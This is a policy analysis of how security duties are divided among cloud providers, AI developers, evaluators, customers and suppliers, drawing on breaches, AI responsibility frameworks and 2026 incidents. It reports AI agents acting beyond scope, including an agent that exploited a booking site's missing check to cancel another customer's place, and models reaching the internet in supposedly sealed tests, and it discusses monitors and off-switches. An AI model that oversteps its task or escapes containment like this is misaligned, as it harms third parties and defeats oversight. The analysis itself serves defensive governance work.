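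This arrangement also hurt Microsoft, which learned of its own failure from a customer, the State Department. The department acted as a second checker with different evidence and caught what Microsoft had missed. Restricting access to the logs reduces the number of customers who can do this.

The Board wrote that charging extra for detailed logs "should stop." It recommended that cloud providers give customers records of all access to their business data at no extra charge and keep those records for at least six months. Microsoft had already announced in July 2023 that it would include more logs in its standard service and keep them for 180 days by default, instead of 90. In November 2023 it launched a wider security programme, the Secure Future Initiative. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024), a member of the Board, credits Microsoft with "significant effort" to improve. The Board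 could recommend changes but could not fine anyone.

In September 2023 Microsoft also published a post explaining how the hackers had probably obtained the key, but it soon realised that it had no evidence for an essential part of the explanation. It corrected the post only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board, and at the end of the review it still didn't know how the theft had happened. When a customer inherits a control from its provider, the provider's word may be the only evidence the customer has, so an error like this can leave the customer unable to judge its own risk.

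### Clear duties, or convenient blame

Without a published division of responsibility, customers might assume that the provider handles everything. IT World Canada's *Why cloud security is everyone's business* calls this a "naive belief" and says it is why companies fail to control how employees use cloud applications. CIS, a non-profit that publishes recommended security settings, argues that the model makes expectations clear, although customers still have to act on them. This clarity helps with containment because an evaluator that has read AWS's page can't reasonably claim it expected AWS to seal its sandbox.

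One objection to this model is that the provider decides how responsibilities are divided, and can give customers tasks they are badly placed to do. In a letter to Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, Senator Ron Wyden argued that if many customers make similar mistakes, the technology itself may need to be safer. Compliance Alliance reports that Wyden also asked whether Amazon had ignored a request from Netflix for extra protection around the metadata service.

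The three breaches support this objection to different degrees. It is weakest for Snowflake's customers, who could have turned on MFA. Capital One could have set its permissions correctly, but a risky default made its mistake far more damaging. The objection is strongest for Exchange Online's customers, who could not protect the key and, in many cases, could not see the evidence of its misuse. The Board adds that cloud providers don't always disclose flaws that they can fix without the customer's help. This spares customers some work but makes it hard for them to judge the provider's reliability.

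Who was at fault is also a separate question from who could have prevented the harm most easily. Snowflake's customers may deserve most of the blame for the thefts, but Snowflake may still have been best placed to prevent them.

### The 99% forecast

People who defend the division often cite a prediction from the research firm Gartner that through 2025 "99% of cloud security failures will be the customer's fault" (Panetta, 2019). The article on Gartner's website, *Is the Cloud Secure?*, gives no data for this and doesn't define fault.

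Other versions of the forecast have different numbers and end dates. IT World Canada quoted 95% through 2020, and Gartner (2018) itself gave at least 95% through 2022. Palo Alto Networks' *Cloud Security Posture Management Insight* quotes at least 99% through 2023, while CIS has at least 95% through 2025. The forecast may have been roughly right, but it is a repeated prediction rather than a measurement.

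Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that identity compromise, such as the theft of login details, played a part in 83% of compromises in the second half of 2025. Attackers also exploited unpatched applications and overly permissive firewall rules that customers had written, while Google says its own infrastructure remained secure. This is consistent with the view that most compromises begin with something the customer is responsible for. But Google, as a provider, has an interest in that conclusion, and its figures cover how compromises happened rather than who was at fault. A stolen password could be the fault of the customer that didn't require MFA or of the provider that made MFA optional.

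Counting failures also ignores how many organisations each one exposes. Suppose 99 customers each make a mistake that exposes only themselves, and one provider makes a mistake that exposes 200 customers. The customers cause 99% of the failures, but the provider's single failure exposes about two-thirds of the affected organisations. The stolen Microsoft key shows how large a provider's failure can be, because it could open essentially any Exchange Online account.

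### Secure defaults and shared fate

Security Boulevard's *Is Your Fate In the Cloud?* (2021), an essay by a former industry analyst, accepts the 99% figure but argues that if customers almost always cause the failures, something is wrong with the arrangement. It asks which companies have more money, knowledge and staff to deal with difficult cloud security problems, those that built the cloud or those that use it.

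Google calls its approach "shared fate". The provider still leaves some controls to customers but does more to help them succeed, by offering safer default settings, ready-made secure designs and help getting cyber insurance. Snowflake describes its MFA requirement as part of a "shared destiny model". The Board wanted all cloud providers to take accountability for their customers' security outcomes.

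Safer defaults protect customers who never open the settings page, and they leave the first decision to the provider, which knows the system best. They work less well if customers can opt out or if the defaults don't apply to existing systems. AWS's new metadata service initially protected only customers who chose it. Snowflake's default of October 2024 covered new accounts, but the thefts had hit existing ones. A compulsory setting solves both problems, but it can break customers' software, which is largely why Snowflake took so long to introduce one.

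Choosing a safe default is harder for outbound traffic than for login. Almost nobody benefits from a password-only login, but many customers have good reason to let their rented machines contact the internet, if only to download updates. If a host blocked all outbound traffic by default, many customers would unblock it at once, and some would allow more than they needed. A host also can't tell which customers are running hacking tests.

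A more practical option would be a ready-made sealed network that evaluators could select. Opening it later would require a second person's approval. The host would be responsible for making the seal work, and the evaluator for selecting the network and testing the seal before each run.

It is less clear that providers share their customers' fate. Insurance can cover a customer's loss without costing the provider anything. Suppose a safer default would cost a provider £1 million to build and would save 10,000 customers £1,000 each in security work. The customers would save £10 million in total, but the provider would pay the full cost, so it might not build the default unless customers, courts or regulators pushed it to. AWS, Snowflake and Microsoft each made their main changes after a large breach, even though AWS had received a warning a year earlier.

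## Shared responsibility frameworks for AI systems

The cloud model divides duties between two parties, but AI products often involve more companies. One may train the model, another may host it, and others may turn it into an agent or use the result. In May and June 2026, two industry groups published frameworks for dividing duties among such companies. Both groups finished their work before that summer's accidents became public, so the accidents are a fair test of how widely the frameworks apply.

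### Five layers and one accountable party

The Coalition for Secure AI is an industry project whose contributors include Anthropic, Meta, Cisco and IBM. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) splits an AI system into five layers.

| Layer | What belongs to it | Accountable party |
|---|---|---|
| AI Business and Usage | Policies, staff training and compliance with regulations | Organisation using the system |
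| AI Information | Data, and who may see it | Organisation using the system; model provider |
| AI Application | The product built on the model, including an agent's tools and limits | Application developer; agent-platform provider |
| AI Platform | The services and machines that run the model | Cloud provider; model provider |
| AI Model Provider | Training, testing and documenting the model | Model provider |

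The central rule of the Coalition for Secure AI's framework is that there should be "exactly one accountable party per activity". The Coalition takes the word "accountable" from RACI charts, which project managers use to separate the party that answers for a result from the "responsible" parties that do the work. But when the Coalition announced the framework, it promised "exactly one responsible party" for each component (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026). Taken literally, that would stop two companies from sharing the work on a component.

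Duties also depend on the operating model, meaning what the customer buys. The Coalition distinguishes finished applications such as ChatGPT, platforms that offer models as building blocks, platforms for building agents, and rented machines. The customer's share of the work generally grows in that order. An evaluator may use two operating models at once by calling the developer's AI model through an API and running the sandbox on rented machines. The Coalition expects such mixtures and suggests defining the operating model for each component.

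Its example is a chatbot that someone tricks into revealing personal data. The model provider is responsible for the model's weakness to such tricks, and the cloud provider for keeping different customers' systems apart. The application developer is responsible for the filters and access limits that should have stopped the leak. The organisation that uses the chatbot is responsible for deciding what data it could access. Investigators can then ask which layer's controls failed, and each company already knows which repairs it has to make.

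The Coalition follows its rule in the detailed tables, where each of the 17 components has one accountable party. In the summary table, 11 of the 20 entries for customers are marked "shared", which is defensible because a layer contains many components. But for rented machines the table lists all five layers as both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed", and by the Coalition's own definitions a layer can't be both. Readers have to turn to the appendix to learn that the provider supplies the computers, storage and network, and the customer runs almost everything else.

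Microsoft's earlier shared responsibility model for AI has only three layers: platform, application and usage. According to the Coalition's comparison, such three-layer models cover two kinds of party and don't address the limits on agents. The Coalition has an interest in the comparison because its own framework is part of it, but it presents that framework as an extension of Microsoft's, and companies can carry over the duties they have already assigned. AWS had not published a shared responsibility model for AI by May 2026.

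### 247 controls and five roles

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security standards, starts from individual controls. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, describes 247 control objectives in 18 groups. Each objective states something an organisation should achieve, such as establishing security boundaries for agents. A spreadsheet records who owns each control, and companies can use a 320-question questionnaire to assess themselves or their suppliers. By the Alliance's count, 85 of the 247 objectives have no counterpart in the EU's AI Act, so a company could comply with the Act without making anyone responsible for them.

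The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025) defines five roles and divides ownership among them. The last column below shows who might fill each role in an external test.

| Role | What it does | Possible match in an external test |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud service provider | Supplies the infrastructure | Host |
| Model provider | Develops, trains and distributes models | Developer |
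| Orchestrated service provider | Supplies platforms that connect and govern models | Evaluator, if it provides the harness |
| Application provider | Builds applications on top of models | Evaluator, which builds an exercise around the model |
| AI customer | Uses AI services or applications | Evaluator, as a user of the developer's model |

The evaluator could claim three of the five roles, and its duties would differ with each.

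The Cloud Security Alliance designed the matrix for general AI services and accepts that agents raise problems it doesn't cover, such as their use of tools that belong to other organisations. The Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) therefore maps the controls onto a ten-layer design for agents and traces accountability when one agent delegates work to another. It also introduces an Agent Owner, which "bears ultimate, non-delegable accountability for all agent actions", even if it hires others to do the work.

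In an external test, either the developer or the evaluator could plausibly be the Agent Owner. The developer trained the model and runs it on its own systems, while the evaluator started the agent and gave it tools and a target. Unless they agree beforehand which of them is the Agent Owner, they may argue about that after an accident, as well as about who was responsible for the firewall.

### Where the evaluator fits, and what happens with the safeguards off

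Neither the Coalition's eight types of participant nor the Alliance's five roles include an outside evaluator. The Coalition's nearest match may be the data provider, which can supply "evaluation datasets", but that role's duties cover the quality, origin and privacy of data, not the network used for a test.

Both frameworks treat testing as something a company must arrange. The Coalition expects model providers to have testers attack their models and to document what the models can do. On that reading, a developer that hires an evaluator is still responsible for the whole test. The Alliance wants independent third parties to carry out regular penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a company's systems to find weaknesses. It addresses this advice to the companies that commission the tests and gives the testers no duties. Penetration tests also differ from the tests of summer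 2026, which measured what a model could do to somebody else's systems.

The Coalition's operating models have no category for a test with the cyber classifiers off. Two general provisions in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) come closer to covering one. The Alliance asks companies to give agents in every environment, including testing, protections that "equal or exceed production standards". A developer that removed a filter for a test would have to compensate, perhaps with stricter network controls.

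The Alliance also tells companies that accept a known risk to record their reasons, get stakeholders to sign off, add measures such as closer monitoring, and revisit the decision on a schedule. AISI's old decision to allow open internet access would have come up for review under this advice, although an annual review might have been too slow for models that improve every few months. Both provisions apply to "All Actors", so the developer and the evaluator have to work out who should approve the combination of missing filters and an open network.

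The Cloud Security Alliance plans to add a Catastrophic Risk Annex covering loss of human oversight and uncontrolled system behaviour. A rule about tests without safeguards would fit well there. According to THE Journal's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Agentic AI Governance Work* (2026), the Alliance planned to write auditable controls by September 2026 and develop ways to validate them by December. Pilot assessments should follow in the first half of 2027.

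### A matrix for one external cyber test

Suppose an evaluator tests an unreleased model on a network that should be closed. The evaluator writes its own harness, builds the sandbox on rented virtual machines and calls the model through the developer's API, with the cyber classifiers turned off. The developer most naturally fits the role of model provider, the evaluator that of application developer, and the company hosting the machines that of cloud provider.

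In the table below, "settled" means the two frameworks either give a party a definite duty or clearly leave it out. "Open" means the parties would have to decide for themselves.

| Control | Developer | Evaluator | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egress | Open: might have to ask for proof | Settled: sets the limits and tests them | Settled: supplies a working network |
| Scope wording | Open: might write the prompt | Open: owns the prompt if it counts as the customer | Settled: no part |
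| Target names | Open: could check them | Open: usually chooses them | Settled: no part |
| Credentials | Settled: issues and revokes keys to the model | Settled: protects keys and gives each agent its own identity | Settled: supplies tools for controlling access |
| Live monitoring | Settled: logs and monitors the model's text | Settled: logs and monitors the agent's commands | Open: might watch for forbidden traffic |
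| Stop decision | Open: can cut off the model | Open: builds the off-switch, but might not decide when to use it | Open: can shut down the machines |
| Notification | Open: might tell the victim | Open: might tell the victim | Settled: reports incidents on its own platform |

Ten of the 21 cells are settled. Five are in the host's column, where the older division of cloud responsibilities is already clear, three are in the evaluator's and two are in the developer's. The frameworks are therefore least helpful where the developer's and evaluator's responsibilities meet, which is where the two misunderstood each other in the Irregular incidents.

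The evaluator's duty to control outbound traffic is fairly clear. The Coalition makes the customer responsible for nearly everything it runs on rented machines, and asks application developers to limit what an agent can reach. If this evaluator had used another company's agent software, that company would share the duty, because the Coalition gives it primary responsibility for safety controls around an agent's tools. The Alliance tells model providers to restrict outbound traffic from their training environments. That instruction doesn't cover a test in another organisation's sandbox, so the developer could reasonably believe it had nothing to check.

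Responsibility for the **scope wording** is harder to assign. For both rented machines and model platforms, the Coalition makes the "customer" responsible for the system prompt, which holds the model's standing instructions. But the evaluator is the developer's customer when it calls the model, and the developer is the evaluator's customer when it pays for the test. Each could therefore conclude that the other should write the scope. Anthropic treated the prompts in Irregular's environment as its own, although the framework would more naturally assign them to Irregular.

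Target names are too specific for a general framework to cover, though one mattered in the Irregular incidents. Any test is likely to depend on a few controls like this that no published list contains. The people who design the test have to add these controls to the list before anyone can take responsibility for them.

The frameworks cover credentials best. The Alliance wants powerful access rights to expire, companies to revoke every key a departing user holds, and each agent to have its own identity so investigators can trace its actions. OpenAI's use of a single credential for many experiments would not have met the last requirement.

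A row can also lack an owner even when it is mostly settled. For **live monitoring**, the Alliance asks all actors to log the inputs and outputs of AI models and watch them for suspicious activity. If the developer and the evaluator both do this, their work overlaps unless they agree who follows up alerts. The Alliance also wants "the accountable party" to be notified immediately if the monitoring system fails, which helps only if the companies have already chosen one.

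The **stop decision** has the opposite problem, because the Coalition specifies the rank of the person who decides but not which company they work for. It requires that people be able to intervene immediately with any autonomous agent, and its example has five levels of intervention. An incident commander can order an immediate halt, while the head of security or another executive decides on an emergency shutdown. In this test, all three companies may employ such people, and the table doesn't indicate whose incident commander is in charge.

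The Alliance asks every company to prepare procedures for notifying regulators, partners, customers and third parties about incidents, and gives model providers specific advice for cases in which someone has stolen, manipulated or altered a model. A model that attacks a third party's website during a test doesn't fit that description well. The victim might hear from three companies or from none, depending on what each company thinks the others have done.

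### A control that needs two parties

The decision to stop a run is also a good test of the rule that each activity should have one accountable party, because ending a run completely can require both the developer's off-switch and the evaluator's. The obvious way to apply the rule is to split the job into two components, each with one owner.

Suppose the developer promises to cut off the model within ten minutes of a request from the evaluator, and the evaluator promises to shut down its machines within ten minutes of learning about a forbidden action. On Saturday the developer's monitor shows the model attacking a real website, and the developer emails the evaluator at an address that nobody reads until Monday. Because the evaluator doesn't know about the attack, it doesn't shut down its machines or ask the developer to cut off the model. The model can therefore continue the attack all weekend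 without either company breaking its promise.

The split leaves neither company accountable for making sure the run has actually stopped. They can fix this by making the evaluator accountable for that result while each company remains responsible for its own switches. The framework allows this arrangement, but the wording of the announcement would not. The evaluator would need the right to have the model cut off at any hour, and the developer would need a phone line staffed at all hours.

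Other controls depend on two parties being free to disagree. Before a test with the filters off, the developer might have to approve their removal, and the evaluator might have to show that the network is closed. If one company were responsible for both approvals, it could accept weak evidence that the network is closed when a release date was near. It is safer to treat the approvals as separate activities, each with an owner who can refuse, and to make one named person accountable for holding the run until both are given. This is consistent with the rule that two companies should not own the same check, because the two approvals are different checks.

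The rule is harder to apply to the agent's behaviour. The Coalition grades agents by autonomy, from L0 for systems that only provide information to L5 for systems that people review afterwards. At the top two levels, the agent-platform provider and the application developer have "shared accountability" for what the agent does. An agent in a hacking test that runs unwatched for many hours probably belongs at one of these levels. The exception exists because an agent's behaviour comes from its software, instructions and tools together, and often no single company controls all of them.

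But the evaluator in this example wrote both the harness and the exercise, so it fills both roles and would alone be responsible for the agent's behaviour. That is hard to accept in a case like Mythos 5, where Anthropic regards one of its own training decisions as a mistake that probably contributed. However, the Coalition does hold model providers accountable for a model's safety systems, so the developer and the evaluator could disagree about whether a failure was a fault in those systems or part of the agent's behaviour.

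The Alliance's Agent Owner role avoids that argument by making one party responsible for everything, but that party may then have to answer for a training fault it could neither see nor correct. A single owner still seems better for containment, because the evaluator can close the network around a model without predicting what the model will do. Responsibility for the model's behaviour is easier to leave with the company that trained it, as AISI and Anthropic did after their own incident.

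### An owner also needs power and evidence

Some of the Coalition's assignments could make an organisation accountable for work it can't control. In its tables, the organisation using a system is accountable for managing identities and access, while the cloud provider does the work. For content filtering, the model provider is accountable, and the organisation using the system does the work. These arrangements are reasonable if the accountable party can give instructions and check whether the other has followed them. A small evaluator can't give many instructions to a large cloud provider, and could end up in the same position as the evaluator in the bank's test.

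The Coalition is stricter about evidence. It wants "verifiable evidence" for every assignment of responsibility, and more of it for more autonomous agents. At the top two levels of autonomy, it says companies should keep full records of what agents do, review their permissions regularly, rehearse each level of intervention, and test the off-switch every month or after each deployment.

The choice between those two intervals matters a great deal for an evaluator that builds a new sandbox for each job and delivers results within three days. With monthly tests, it could pass on the first of the month and then run several jobs before the next test, each in a sandbox whose off-switch nobody had tried. If tests are required at every deployment and the companies count each new sandbox as a deployment, every sandbox's off-switch is tested.

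The Coalition also lists the minimum evidence that a buyer should request from model providers, cloud providers, agent-platform providers and sellers of finished AI products. Evaluators are missing from this list too, so a developer could follow it exactly and still hire an evaluator without asking for evidence that the sandbox is closed.

The Cloud Security Alliance gives owners some ways to get evidence. It advises companies to record who owns each control, have the owners report regularly, and include monitoring and a right to audit in their service agreements. An evaluator and a developer that did this would have filled in most of the open cells before their first run. Neither framework requires it, and the Coalition leaves the consequences of a failure to contracts, internal policy and the law.

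## Boundaries in deployment: vendors, customers and agents

The Coalition and the Alliance probably overlooked evaluators because both were writing mainly for AI products in everyday use, which can seldom run on a sealed network. A test has a plan, an invented target and an end date, but an agent that books appointments or answers customers has to work with real websites and accounts, sometimes for months. Its containment depends mostly on permissions, meaning which accounts the agent can use and what each account is allowed to do.

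More companies are also involved, and they have at least three boundaries to look after.

| Boundary | What it limits | Who can usually set it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Which people and programs can send it requests | Developer; any host or vendor that passes requests on |
| The model's reach | What its actions can affect through a customer's accounts | Customer; maker of the agent software; owner of each website the agent uses |
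| Suppliers' reach | What other companies' software can read or change inside the developer or the customer | Company that installs the software; supplier |

### Who may reach the model: the Mythos leak

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give a limited group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model for finding software flaws that it considered too dangerous to release to the general public. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), citing documents and an unnamed source, a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model the same day and had used it regularly since. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments".

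One member of the group that gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access to Anthropic's services. The group also had information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reports that the group used both to guess where the model was. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* specifies that they guessed its web address.

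The server that receives a request for a restricted model should check whether the account behind it has permission to use that model, so that guessing the address is not enough to get access. Either nobody had set up this check or the contractor's account passed it when it should have failed.

Anthropic could have run the check itself if the requests went straight to its servers. If they went through a system the vendor ran, the vendor may have had to run the check, and Anthropic could only have insisted on proof that it had. No public account explains which company was supposed to do this. Anthropic chose who would get the model, so it was responsible for keeping everyone else out, and it seems more likely to have neglected that duty than to have been confused about it. The vendor, however, may not have known that its accounts could access Mythos.

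Monitoring also seems to have failed, since the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic's reference to "a report" suggests it learned of the problem from outside. According to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, Anthropic found no evidence that the activity had spread beyond the vendor's environment. It does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation.

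David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen" because about 40 companies had the model and thousands of their employees could probably use it. His warning is fair in general, but the reported route went through Anthropic's own contractor, so a shorter customer list would not have prevented the leak. The risk of a leak through a customer still rises with the number of customers. In June Anthropic added 150 organisations, bringing the total to about 200, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). If each organisation had an independent 1% chance of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 33% with 40 organisations and 87% with 200.

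### Customers in an evaluator's position

Organisations on the list use Mythos to find flaws before criminals do. Dudley and Burke (2026) report in *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever*, based on documents they reviewed, that Microsoft's early results included hundreds of bugs, many of them critical. The model found them faster than Microsoft could fix them.

This defensive work has much in common with a hacking test. The model looks for ways to break in, and its commands may run on the customer's machines, inside a sandbox the customer built. Mythos 5, a later model, also runs without cyber classifiers, so containment depends largely on the customer's network and monitoring. Anthropic likewise groups some early-access partners with cyber evaluators because both work with reduced safeguards.

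After the summer's accidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Partners should seal the network, state the scope and confirm that the task is solvable. They should also have the model examine the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, under close human supervision and with no internet connection. During the run, a monitor that knows the scope should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If it detects a violation, it should alert a person and end the exercise.

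These practices apply in full to partners that run cyber evaluations with their own harnesses, sandboxes or agents. They don't apply to customers of safeguarded models such as Claude Fable 5. Mythos 5 customers that are looking for flaws in their own products, rather than testing the model, fall between these two groups. At the end of August, Anthropic was still developing "companion practices" for these customers, who already had the unfiltered model.

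Copying the evaluators' rules would not be enough, because a customer's targets are real.

| Practice for evaluators | How well it suits a customer checking its own software |
|---|---|
| No internet access by default | Well for source code or a copy of a product, but poorly for a live service |
| State the targets and permitted actions | Fairly well, although a product often contains other companies' code and connects to their systems |
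| Confirm that the task is solvable | Poorly, because nobody knows beforehand whether there is a flaw to find |
| Monitor the run and end it if the model leaves its scope | Well, if the customer keeps an accurate list of what it owns |

A customer can tell the model that finding nothing is an acceptable result, even though it can't promise that a flaw exists. A similar instruction made Anthropic's research model give up on an impossible task in replays.

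Customers may also object to the developer's monitoring. A transcript of a successful search for vulnerabilities lists flaws that nobody has fixed yet, so a customer has good reason not to want the developer to keep a copy. But Anthropic found its own incidents by searching old transcripts. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system meant to satisfy both sides by combining zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. The monitor has to detect a problem as it happens, because investigators will have little or nothing to search later. Customers that refuse retention therefore need to keep good records of their own.

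### What the model may reach: the gym booking

Most people who run agents have no test plan and no security staff. In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant was OpenClaw, an open-source program built on Claude, according to The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website*. Its user, identified only as Andrew, had asked it to move him up a class waiting list. It found a part of the booking site that, it later told him, had "zero authorisations checks on cancelling other people's reservations", and it removed another customer.

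The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) describes that customer's loss as a place on the waiting list, whereas Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes it as a place in the class. The directorate adds that the agent could not reverse what it had done.

The missing check on cancellations was the simplest control to fix. Any site that lets customers cancel bookings needs to make sure the bookings are theirs, and only the people who ran the booking system could add that check. Their duty was clear, but they had not carried it out. The directorate advises online services to use appropriate authentication, which establishes who a user is. Authentication alone might not have helped, because the site could have identified Andrew's account correctly and still let it cancel someone else's place.

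Responsibility for setting the agent's limits is harder to assign. Anthropic trained the model, OpenClaw's developers wrote the program that carries out its commands, and Andrew installed and ran that free program and typed the request. In doing so, he took on much of an evaluator's role. He may never have thought that he needed to tell the agent not to interfere with other people's bookings, and no contract or procedure made that anyone else's job. AISI left a similar gap when it did not write down limits on internet use.

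The directorate tells users to keep agents to low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and review and approve their actions, particularly where other people may be affected. This makes the user the control owner, which is reasonable for permissions that only the user can grant. But approval works only if the user can understand the request. Andrew would probably have refused a request to "remove another member from the list", but he might have approved one to "update the booking".

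Narrower permissions might not have prevented the harm either. A customer's gym account is presumably meant for managing that customer's own bookings, but the site did not enforce that limit. Anyone who gives an agent an account therefore relies on the website to enforce the account's limits, and the website's owner may not know that agents are using it. Axios lists the model's maker, the cloud provider, the company that deployed the agent and the user as parties that might share responsibility for harm an agent causes. In this case, the website's owner also belongs on that list.

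### What a supplier's software may reach: Salesloft Drift

Companies also give other companies' software access to their systems, and often leave that access in place for years. Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, a sales software company. Many of its customers had connected it to Salesforce, where businesses keep records about their own customers. Drift made these connections with OAuth tokens. A token lets one program use an account on another service without the password, so a thief who has one can usually skip the login, including any multi-factor authentication.

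From 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August, thieves used stolen Drift tokens to copy large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The thieves searched the data for passwords, AWS keys and Snowflake tokens, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). One supplier's failure could therefore give them access to systems that had no connection with Drift.

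Salesloft was responsible for protecting the tokens in its own product, which its customers couldn't do for it. There is little sign that anyone was confused about this duty. Google's investigators don't explain how the thieves got the tokens, so their account doesn't show whether Salesloft was careless or faced an unusually capable attacker.

Customers were responsible for other controls. They could have connected Drift only to what it needed, kept passwords out of their sales and support records, and watched the logs for unusual exports. The thieves deleted traces of their searches, but the logs survived. Customers that gave a chat program access to everything, or stored passwords where it could read them, made the theft worse. The number of customers that did so isn't public.

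Several parties could also cut off the stolen tokens. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known theft, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Salesloft wrongly indicated at the time that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, investigators confirmed that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens, and the investigators advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

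A customer that relied on Salesloft's first statement could have left other connections open for another week. Customers could have revoked their tokens sooner, but they depended on Salesloft to tell them which ones were at risk. In such a case, it is safer to revoke every connection to the supplier and restore each one only after there is evidence that it is secure.

### Cathedral's way into Anthropic

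A similar weakness affected Anthropic in October 2026. Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools, used AI agents to enter some of Anthropic's internal systems through business software bought from other companies. Former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded the startup a few months earlier. Cathedral did this under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers who look for and report flaws (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

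The two companies agree that the agents got in but disagree about much else. The main source for their positions below is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Washington Post's investigation.

| Question | Cathedral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How long did it take? | Less than 12 hours | Cathedral first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software |
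| What did the agents reach? | Meeting records, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about advanced models | A limited part of its sales, HR and IT systems, but no model weights, AI code or customers' conversations with Claude |
| Did Cathedral follow the rules? | It kept its access to data to the minimum | It broke some of the programme's rules and did not disclose everything it had done |
| How serious was it? | A wake-up call for American companies | Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security |

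Both versions of the timing could be true if Cathedral counted only the successful part of its work. Each company has an interest in its own version. Cathedral sells protection against this kind of attack and has contracts with federal agencies, while Anthropic has to reassure customers who trust it with their data. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, quotes Anthropic's statement that its monitoring flagged "some of" the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic shut off access the same day. The monitoring therefore caught part of the activity but may have missed the rest.

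The software makers were responsible for flaws in their own code, and only they could fix those flaws for every customer. Anthropic was responsible for choosing the software and deciding what it could reach. It could also switch the software off, and did so until the makers confirmed they had fixed the flaws. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Post. He considered the findings significant and the problem common and difficult, but thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. If he is right, Anthropic had a clear duty to manage them and only partly met it.

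Anthropic had been working on its security since April, and had temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Its published results include fewer accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, and computing clusters that block outbound traffic by default, but they don't mention suppliers' business software. Cathedral's agents didn't reach the weights, and protecting those first makes sense because a thief who copied them could run the model outside Anthropic's control. But ordinary business information can also help an intruder, as it did when the forum group used details from Mercor to find Mythos.

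Anthropic turned the software back on after its makers confirmed the repairs. Anthropic could have checked the repairs itself by having someone try the same route again, but no such attempt appears in the public accounts.

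## Contracts, and who should own the boundary

A developer has no automatic right to inspect an evaluator's network, read its logs or shut down its machines, just as Anthropic could not inspect its software suppliers at will. It has to negotiate those rights in the testing contract, preferably before it gives the evaluator access to the model, because either side can still withdraw at that point.

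### What a testing contract can fix

The wording in this table is invented, but it shows how a clause can sound protective and still leave a control without an owner.

| Term | Wording that leaves a gap | Wording that closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "The evaluator will test the model's hacking ability" | The evaluator lists the permitted targets and actions and puts the list in the prompt |
| Isolation | "The parties will keep the test secure" | The evaluator blocks all traffic except to the model's API |
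| Proof before each run | "The evaluator will maintain isolation" | The evaluator tries to reach the internet from every machine, and the developer activates the key only after seeing the result |
| Monitoring | "The parties will monitor the test" | The evaluator watches commands and traffic, and a named person answers alerts at any hour |
| Right to stop | "Either party may end this agreement" | Either party can halt a run at once, without penalty |
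| Notification | "Promptly" | Within 24 hours of finding an open path, even if no model used it |
| Transcripts and logs | "On reasonable request" | Each party keeps its records for two years and shares them within two days of an incident |
| Indemnity | "Each party bears its own losses" | The owner of a failed control covers the other party's losses, up to a stated sum |
| Insurance | No clause | The evaluator's policy covers damage that an AI agent does to outsiders |

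Notification deadlines matter most when an evaluator works for several developers. Anthropic told Irregular about its incidents on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI about the related one two days later. AISI took six days to tell OpenAI what its agents had done. With a 24-hour deadline, OpenAI would have heard sooner from AISI and perhaps from Irregular, although Irregular may have needed the time to work out who else was affected.

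The evaluator must also be free to give the warning. METR (2026) sorts the information it holds into six levels of confidentiality, and its policy covers its relationships with developers as well as their secrets. An evaluator with similar duties might learn of a fault from one customer and hesitate to warn another. The contract can allow the evaluator to describe the fault without naming the customer that found it.

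If the duty to notify begins only when someone suffers harm, an evaluator that finds an unused open path can close it without telling anyone. A better trigger is the "near-miss", which NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the voluntary American guidance on model tests, defines as an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An internet connection in a supposedly sealed test fits that definition.

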